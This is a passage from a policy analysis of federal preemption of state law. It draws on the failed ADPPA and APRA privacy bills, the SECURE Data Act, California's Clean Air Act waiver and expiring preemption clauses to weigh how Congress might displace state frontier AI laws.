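The bill's sponsors tried to settle two disputes at once by combining a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach of the statute, with a ceiling. Democrats generally wanted the right to sue, and Republicans generally wanted the ceiling. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compares the ADPPA with earlier proposals from each party. A bill from Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, combined private lawsuits with a floor. A 2021 draft by House Republicans combined a ceiling with no private lawsuits.

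The bill would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, and individuals could not have sued under it until two years after that. They could have recovered only their actual losses and legal costs, with no fixed sum per violation, and could not have sued at all over the bill's central limit on data collection. Adults who had signed an arbitration agreement would mostly have remained bound by it.

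The committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. Before that vote, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, tried to turn the ceiling into a floor. Her text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2022), would have saved any state law whose protection for consumers "is greater than the protection provided by this Act". The wording closely follows the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act but omits the federal agency's role in deciding whether a state law is more protective, which would have left that decision to the courts.

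She lost by 8 votes to 48. Democrats had a majority on the committee, so many of the votes against her came from her own party. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the committee, said the amendment "would reject all the efforts to come to a compromise", according to IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*. He also argued that no state had a law as strong as the bill. Billy Long, a Missouri Republican, asked why the members were there if they were going to keep California's law.

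### Why the House never voted in 2022

California's officials continued to oppose the bill, and on 28 July the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) voted unanimously to oppose it. The agency's director, Ashkan Soltani, told the Los Angeles Times that Congress did not need to preempt California's law to protect everyone else, and that Californians would lose their right to opt out of AI profiling. The state's attorney general and nine counterparts from other states also asked Congress for a federal floor, so that states could respond to changes in technology.

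On 1 September Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a San Francisco Democrat, opposed the bill as written. She said California had to keep "offering and enforcing the nation's strongest privacy rights", in a statement quoted by Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). According to the trade group ACA International, which published more of the statement, she also praised the right to seek damages in court, so she wasn't objecting to private lawsuits. She promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns, but the House never voted on the bill.

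Preemption was therefore the main obstacle in the House. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, believed it could pass without every Californian's vote. "I think we have the votes", she said in Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. If she was right, the Speaker's control of the schedule mattered more than how many members disliked the ceiling. University of Virginia School of Law's *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation* called California and Pelosi the "one obstacle" to House passage, but described the bill's prospects in the Senate as uncertain.

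The Senate might well have stopped the bill. Cantwell said it had "major enforcement holes", apparently meaning the delays and arbitration rules. She and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, also complained that it lacked a broad duty of loyalty, meaning a ban on using people's data to harm them. Cantwell's own bill set a floor, but in 2024 she co-wrote one with a ceiling and a stronger right for individuals to sue, which suggests that her objection to weak enforcement was sincere and that preemption was not her main complaint.

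Many advocates who usually oppose preemption accepted it in 2022. EPIC, which now contests federal preemption of AI laws, supported the ADPPA and published a letter, *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), in which 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups urged Pelosi to hold a vote. Only five states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, and the groups thought the federal protections were worth more than the state laws they would replace. Opponents objected because they were comparing the bill with the strongest of those five laws, and Californians for Consumer Privacy's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) called it a "Trojan horse."

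### Why the 2024 bill lost its committee vote

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who by then chaired the House committee, released the APRA as a draft on 7 April 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) notes that the draft incorporated parts of the ADPPA. It kept a general preemption rule with a list of saved categories, and added a statement that Congress wanted a uniform national standard, which a company could have cited as evidence of Congress's purpose when arguing obstacle preemption.

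The main change was the draft's treatment of Illinois and California. It no longer saved the Illinois biometric act by name, but it let people sue under the federal act for the damages the Illinois act provided, if the conduct took place mainly in Illinois. It did something similar for data breaches in California. Illinois residents could still have won those damages, but their legislature would no longer have controlled the duties that companies owed them. This let the sponsors propose one national rule without making people in those states give up valuable claims.

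The April draft also dropped the two-year wait for private lawsuits and let people avoid arbitration if they had suffered a substantial privacy harm. These changes addressed Cantwell's complaints from 2022, but they reduced the bill's support on the right. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on her committee, said he could not back a bill that empowered trial lawyers. Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed allowing private lawsuits, and they thought the ceiling had too many exceptions. California officials again asked for a floor.

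The last dispute was over civil rights. A draft of the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) contained a section, "Civil rights and algorithms", that would have barred companies from using personal data to discriminate. House Republicans removed the section from the 20 June version. Civil rights groups that had worked for a federal privacy law then turned against the bill, and some Democrats objected too.

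McMorris Rodgers called off the committee markup, a session to amend and vote on the bill, minutes before it was due to begin on 27 June. House Republican leaders had made clear that they opposed the bill, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise objected in particular to letting individuals sue. Pallone blamed the leadership for interfering with the committee's work.

Preemption contributed only indirectly to the bill's failure. The leaders who stopped the bill favored preempting state law, and those of their allies who complained about the preemption section wanted it to displace more. The leaders objected to the private lawsuits that Republicans had to allow in exchange for preemption. If the sponsors had removed the lawsuits, they would probably have lost Cantwell and most Democrats, who would then have had little reason to accept a ceiling.

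### The SECURE Data Act drops the exchange

In April 2026 John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act, with eight Republican cosponsors, including Jay Obernolte of the FRONTIER Act. U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) would let consumers see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Section 15 would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", with no exceptions.

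| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "covered by" the act | Those "covered by" the act | Those that relate to its provisions |
| Exceptions | Nineteen, including three state statutes by name | Listed categories; some Illinois and California damages carried into federal law | None |
| Private lawsuits | After a two-year wait | No two-year wait | None |
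| Civil rights | New ban on discriminatory uses of data | Similar ban, removed in June | Repeats existing federal law |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans only |
| Furthest step | Full committee approval | Subcommittee approval | Subcommittee hearing |

The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the SECURE Data Act, but they would first have to give a company 45 days to fix the problem. If the company fixed it, there would be no violation. The bill would not give people a new right to sue, and it would remove an existing one by repealing the federal Video Privacy Protection Act, which lets people sue companies that disclose what they watch.

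At a hearing on 3 June, Pallone called the preemption "sweeping" and said it would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data-breach notices, civil rights and children's online safety, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The ADPPA's list of exceptions had preserved state laws on the first four subjects. Pallone's claim about breach notices is well supported, since the new bill has a section on data security. His claim about wiretapping is more doubtful, because a judge might find that a wiretapping law has too little to do with consumer data rights, and the bill gives judges almost no guidance on how to decide.

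Section 15 could also displace state rules for organizations that the bill exempts. Nonprofits and most companies that handle fewer than 100,000 people's data would owe no federal duties. But the clause preempts state laws based on their subject, regardless of whom they cover, so a nonprofit could argue that its state's privacy law no longer applied to it either. A court might reject that argument as absurd, but the drafters could have ruled it out by adding one sentence to the bill.

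The bill handles timing better than the July FRONTIER Act does. Its consumer rights would take effect one year after enactment and its preemption two years after enactment, so states could keep enforcing their own laws in the meantime. But federal enforcement would also begin only after two years, so for twelve months people would have new federal rights that no official could enforce.

No markup appears to have followed the June hearing, and the bill will lapse in January. It avoids the lawsuits that Republican leaders rejected in 2024 but offers Democrats little in exchange for the ceiling. Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would limit the state's ability to respond to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

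### Where AI differs from privacy

While Congress failed to agree on a privacy law, the number of states with comprehensive ones rose from five in 2022 to 22 by June 2026. Each new law strengthened the industry's complaint about a patchwork, but it also gave another state's officials and residents something to lose from preemption. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and those laws impose similar duties, so Congress could still replace them with a federal law of about the same strength. That will be harder if twenty states have such laws.

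Congress can also name the laws it wants to displace more easily when there are only a few. The ADPPA's drafters had to displace a whole field and then save parts of it, so any kind of law they failed to think of would have been preempted. A frontier AI bill could name three statutes, describe the duties they impose, and leave other state laws alone. The description would have to be precise, because naming the three statutes alone would not stop a fourth state from copying them.

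A patchwork of state laws costs businesses less for frontier AI than for privacy. Shops, airlines and app makers all handle personal data, while the frontier AI laws cover a handful of companies with large legal departments. The House committee's report on the ADPPA cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that fifty different privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The estimate assumes that every state passes its own law, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The contrast with privacy is weaker for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which reach many more businesses than the frontier laws do.

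Companies had also begun to treat the strictest privacy law as a national standard. In a July 2022 letter to Pelosi, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), Anthony Rendon, then Speaker of California's Assembly, wrote that companies "have defaulted to California's standards". But he was arguing against preemption, and a company could still show its opt-out button only to Californians. AI developers would have less choice about following a state's rules nationwide if the state regulated the model itself. The frontier laws don't yet do that, and several of the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them.

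The dispute over private lawsuits is also less acute for a frontier AI bill. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave enforcement to the state attorney general, so Congress could displace both without taking away anyone's right to sue under them. The bill's sponsors would not need to offer a new private right of action to replace a lost one, as the APRA's sponsors did for Illinois. They would face the same dispute if they tried to displace ordinary tort suits or state AI laws that individuals can enforce.

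## California's waiver and expiry dates: letting states act by permission or later

Congress can also generally bar state rules but let states act with a federal agency's permission or after a set date. The leading example of permission is the waiver that lets California regulate pollution from new cars, which has lasted more than half a century but is now in serious trouble. The June draft of the Great American AI Act used a date instead.

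### At most two standards for new cars

The Clean Air Act sets a floor for factories and power plants, because section 116 lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones but not weaker ones. For new cars, it sets a ceiling with an exception for one state, though people often describe the Act as a floor. In a September 2026 statement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said federal emission standards should be "a baseline to protect our future, not a ceiling", which differs from the law Congress passed for cars.

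Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act forbids every state to "adopt or attempt to enforce any standard" on emissions from new motor vehicles. Congress enacted the ban in 1967 to spare carmakers a patchwork of state rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Early discussions favored preempting every state, but California's delegation negotiated an exception. Under section 209(b), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for any state that adopted its own emission standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had done so. States can still regulate how people use cars already on the road, much as the AI bills would let them regulate the use of AI models.

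To get a waiver, California must determine that its standards are "in the aggregate" at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones, so it can be laxer on one pollutant if it makes up for this on others. The EPA holds a hearing and must then grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, that the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), which requires regulators to consider technical feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need to adapt. A car that meets California's standards under a waiver also counts as meeting the federal ones.

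Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states with federally approved clean-air plans adopt California's standards without asking the EPA. They must give manufacturers two years' notice and copy the standards exactly, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of standards, the federal one and California's. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new cars and light trucks.

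### How durable the permission has been

California had made more than 100 waiver requests by 2025. The EPA had denied only one and withdrawn only one waiver, both over greenhouse gases. The agency denied the request in 2008, reasoning that these gases spread evenly around the globe, so California had no local problem that its own standards would solve. A year later, under President Obama, it asked instead whether California needed its own vehicle program as a whole, given the state's smog, and granted the waiver. It used the same broad test in 2013 to approve the Advanced Clean Cars program. In 2019 the first Trump administration returned to the narrower 2008 test and withdrew much of the 2013 waiver, which the Biden administration restored in 2022.

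Even a friendly agency could take years to decide.

| California rule | Request | EPA decision | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases from cars, 2009 onward | December 2005 | Denied 2008, granted July 2009 | Sent to Congress, June 2026 |
| Electric truck sales | December 2021 | Granted April 2023 | Cancelled June 2025 |
| Nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks | January 2022 | Granted January 2025 | Cancelled June 2025 |
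| Lawn equipment and other small engines | December 2022 | Granted January 2025 | Sent to Congress, June 2026 |
| Advanced Clean Cars II, which phases out new gasoline-only cars by 2035 | May 2023 | Granted January 2025 | Cancelled June 2025 |

Congress made the 2025 cancellations under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn a new federal rule by a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the act covers, concluded that waivers were not rules, because a waiver decides one state's request rather than applying generally. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed. Republican senators then voted for a new procedural rule that let the resolutions pass by simple majority anyway, and President Trump signed all three on 12 June 2025.

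A cancellation by Congress is much harder to undo than the 2019 withdrawal. Once Congress has overturned a rule, no agency may reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. If the cancellations stand, a future president who supports California's standards could not restore them without Congress.

A year later the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the one it had granted in 2009. It argued that waivers have national effects because other states can copy the standards they allow. This is a fair point in practice, but the EPA had rejected that argument in 2009, explaining that a waiver directly settles only California's rights and that other states act under a separate section.

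Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the move on 2 September 2026 in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Each of the four waiver decisions had stated that the Congressional Review Act did not apply "because this action is not a rule". The EPA told the court that it had determined the waivers to be rules, but also that it had merely sent Congress a report. Howell called this "Orwellian doublethink". The act shields decisions made under it from judicial review, but she held that courts can still decide whether something is a rule. Otherwise an agency could call any decision a rule, send it to Congress and escape review. Her order is a preliminary injunction, so she found only that California was likely to win.

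The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). On 4 November Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked the appeals court to reverse Howell's ruling, arguing that she had usurped Congress's authority over its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast track on the four waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

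California and ten other states are challenging the 2025 cancellations in the Northern District of California. That case was also still pending in November. At a February hearing, Judge Haywood Gilliam said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. The states have a harder case than California had before Howell. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, notes in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers* that judges may be more hesitant to undo an act of Congress than an agency's decision.

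Permission under one federal statute doesn't necessarily protect a state from preemption under another. In March 2026 the Justice Department sued under the federal fuel-economy law to stop California's first Advanced Clean Cars program, according to *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress* (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026). That law displaces state rules "related to" fuel economy standards, and a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend largely on how much fuel it burns.

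### What an AI waiver would need

Published proposals for an AI waiver are rare. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) proposes a cooperative alternative to the failed 2025 moratorium that includes waivers, federal baselines and joint rulemaking. The Clean Air Act provides a more detailed model, but Congress would have to change several parts of it for AI.

Congress would first have to choose which states could apply. If every state with a frontier AI law by the end of 2026 qualified, California, New York and Illinois could each seek a waiver, and developers could face four sets of rules. Carmakers learned that they could live with two standards but not more, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Congress could keep the number to two by making only California eligible and letting other states copy its rules exactly. California has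 a good claim because SB 53 came first and many of the largest developers are based there. Singling it out would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected Ohio's argument that California's car waiver violated the equal sovereignty of the states.

This would be hard to win political support for. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that several Republican supporters of the moratorium wanted to stop California and New York from deciding the nation's AI policy. Congress could instead reserve the second standard for the first state to apply successfully, but states might then rush to file weak proposals.

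The Commerce Department would be the obvious agency to decide waiver requests, since it would write the federal requirements under the FRONTIER Act. But it would then be judging departures from its own rules, possibly under a president who opposed state AI laws. Congress could limit this problem by requiring approval unless the department made a specific finding against the state, as it did in section 209(b). The department would also need a deadline. The EPA took almost three years to decide on California's rule for heavy trucks, and an AI developer might replace its leading model several times in that period. If waivers took effect automatically after, say, 90 days, the department couldn't defeat a request by ignoring it.

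The "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test would work badly for AI. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger people in Ohio as much as people in California, so under the EPA's 2008 reasoning neither state would qualify. Congress also had a better reason for the car waiver, which was that California could test new controls, and that reason would carry over to AI. In 1967 Senator George Murphy of California said his state would act as "a testing agent for various types of controls", and the first federal emission standards borrowed largely from California's. An AI statute could drop the local-need requirement and make the state publish evidence on how well its rule worked.

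Judging whether a state's rules were "at least as protective" would be harder for AI than for cars. Engineers can measure the grams of pollution a car emits per mile, but there is no agreed measure of how much a safety framework reduces risk. Officials would also struggle to rank two different kinds of audit, as they would under a federal floor.

If Congress copied the car statute, California could declare its own kind of audit more protective, and the department could reject that judgment only if it was arbitrary. Developers would then follow California's audit rules instead of the federal ones. A safer test would require the state to keep every federal duty and add to them. Officials could apply that test by comparing the state and federal texts, but it would prevent states from trying a different kind of audit in place of the federal one. Allowing states to try such substitutes is one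 of the main reasons to have a waiver.

A carmaker can build one version of a car for California and another for Texas, but an AI developer could manage a second standard only for duties such as reports and audits. If California required a change to the model itself, the developer would probably make that change everywhere or keep the model out of the state, so the waiver would not keep the two standards separate.

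Carmakers often preferred one standard. In 2009, California agreed with the Obama administration and the industry to treat cars that met federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, so that manufacturers could sell one fleet nationwide. After the 2019 withdrawal of California's waiver, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the state to keep cutting emissions anyway. AI developers might similarly choose to follow the stricter of two standards.

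A waiver would make most sense for duties such as audits and disclosure, if Congress wanted states to experiment but feared fifty different versions. It would give a second regulator more chance to correct federal mistakes than a ceiling would, while subjecting developers to fewer different rules than a floor might. But under a floor, states can set stricter rules without federal permission, and the existing frontier laws are broadly alike. On present evidence, requiring federal approval would address a problem that has barely appeared. A waiver is more attractive as a compromise in a bill that would otherwise set an absolute ceiling.

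Drafters of such a compromise would have to plan for a hostile president or Congress. They could list the only grounds for withdrawing a waiver, protect waivers from preemption under other federal laws, and declare that a waiver is not a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That declaration would strengthen a state's case in court, but it might not stop a Senate majority from voting to use the Act's fast track anyway, as it did in 2025.

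### Preemption with an expiry date

The June draft limited preemption to three years, but the July FRONTIER Act dropped that limit. A time limit can make sense when Congress doesn't yet know which state rules it will want to keep. It also gives a new federal system time to start working before developers face further state requirements.

The limit did not satisfy critics of the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the bill "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards". The limit also did not address Bullock's concern about future state laws, because the ban would have covered roughly the years he worried about most.

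Anyone who accepts a ceiling because it is temporary also has to consider whether Congress will let it expire, since in two well-known cases Congress did not.

Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1996 to displace state laws on several subjects, including how long bad debts stay on a credit report and what lenders must do when they supply information. From 1 January 2004, the amendments would have let states pass new laws that gave consumers more protection. Banks and other lenders wanted to keep national rules, and Congress made the preemption permanent in December 2003, a few weeks before the deadline, so states never regained that power. The deadline gave consumer advocates leverage over Congress, and consumers got concessions in return, including a free annual credit report and new protections against identity theft.

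The Internet Tax Freedom Act is closer to a moratorium. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce and from taxing internet access, though states that already taxed access could continue. It renewed the ban repeatedly, but let it lapse for about five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016 and ended the exception for existing access taxes in 2020.

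Two cases are too few to show that temporary preemption always becomes permanent, and an expiry date does change who has to persuade Congress. States need a new federal law to recover their authority from a permanent ceiling, whereas the industry needs a new law to extend a temporary one. AI developers might struggle to get that extension, because the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium by a wide margin. But the Center for American Progress (2025) described limits on state AI laws as a top priority for the industry, so developers would have a strong reason to seek renewal, and they would have three years to prepare.

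The consequences of expiry also depend on the wording. If only the preemption lapses, the federal duties remain and become a floor. If the whole statute lapses, the federal duties end just as states regain the power to regulate developers. A clause that bars states only from enforcing their laws would let them pass new ones to enforce once it expires. A clause that also bars them from adopting laws, as section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act would, could leave them with no laws ready when it expires.

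Congress could also end preemption if the federal government failed to carry out specified duties, instead of on a fixed date. For example, states could regain their authority over audits if the Commerce Department had not licensed a suitable verifier within a year, or over safety frameworks if the department missed an annual review of the requirements. This would address the fear that a federal regulator might do nothing while a ceiling kept the states from acting. The triggers would have to be events that a court could easily verify, such as a missed deadline. If states regained their authority whenever federal safeguards became "inadequate", they and the developers would end up in court over whether that had happened.
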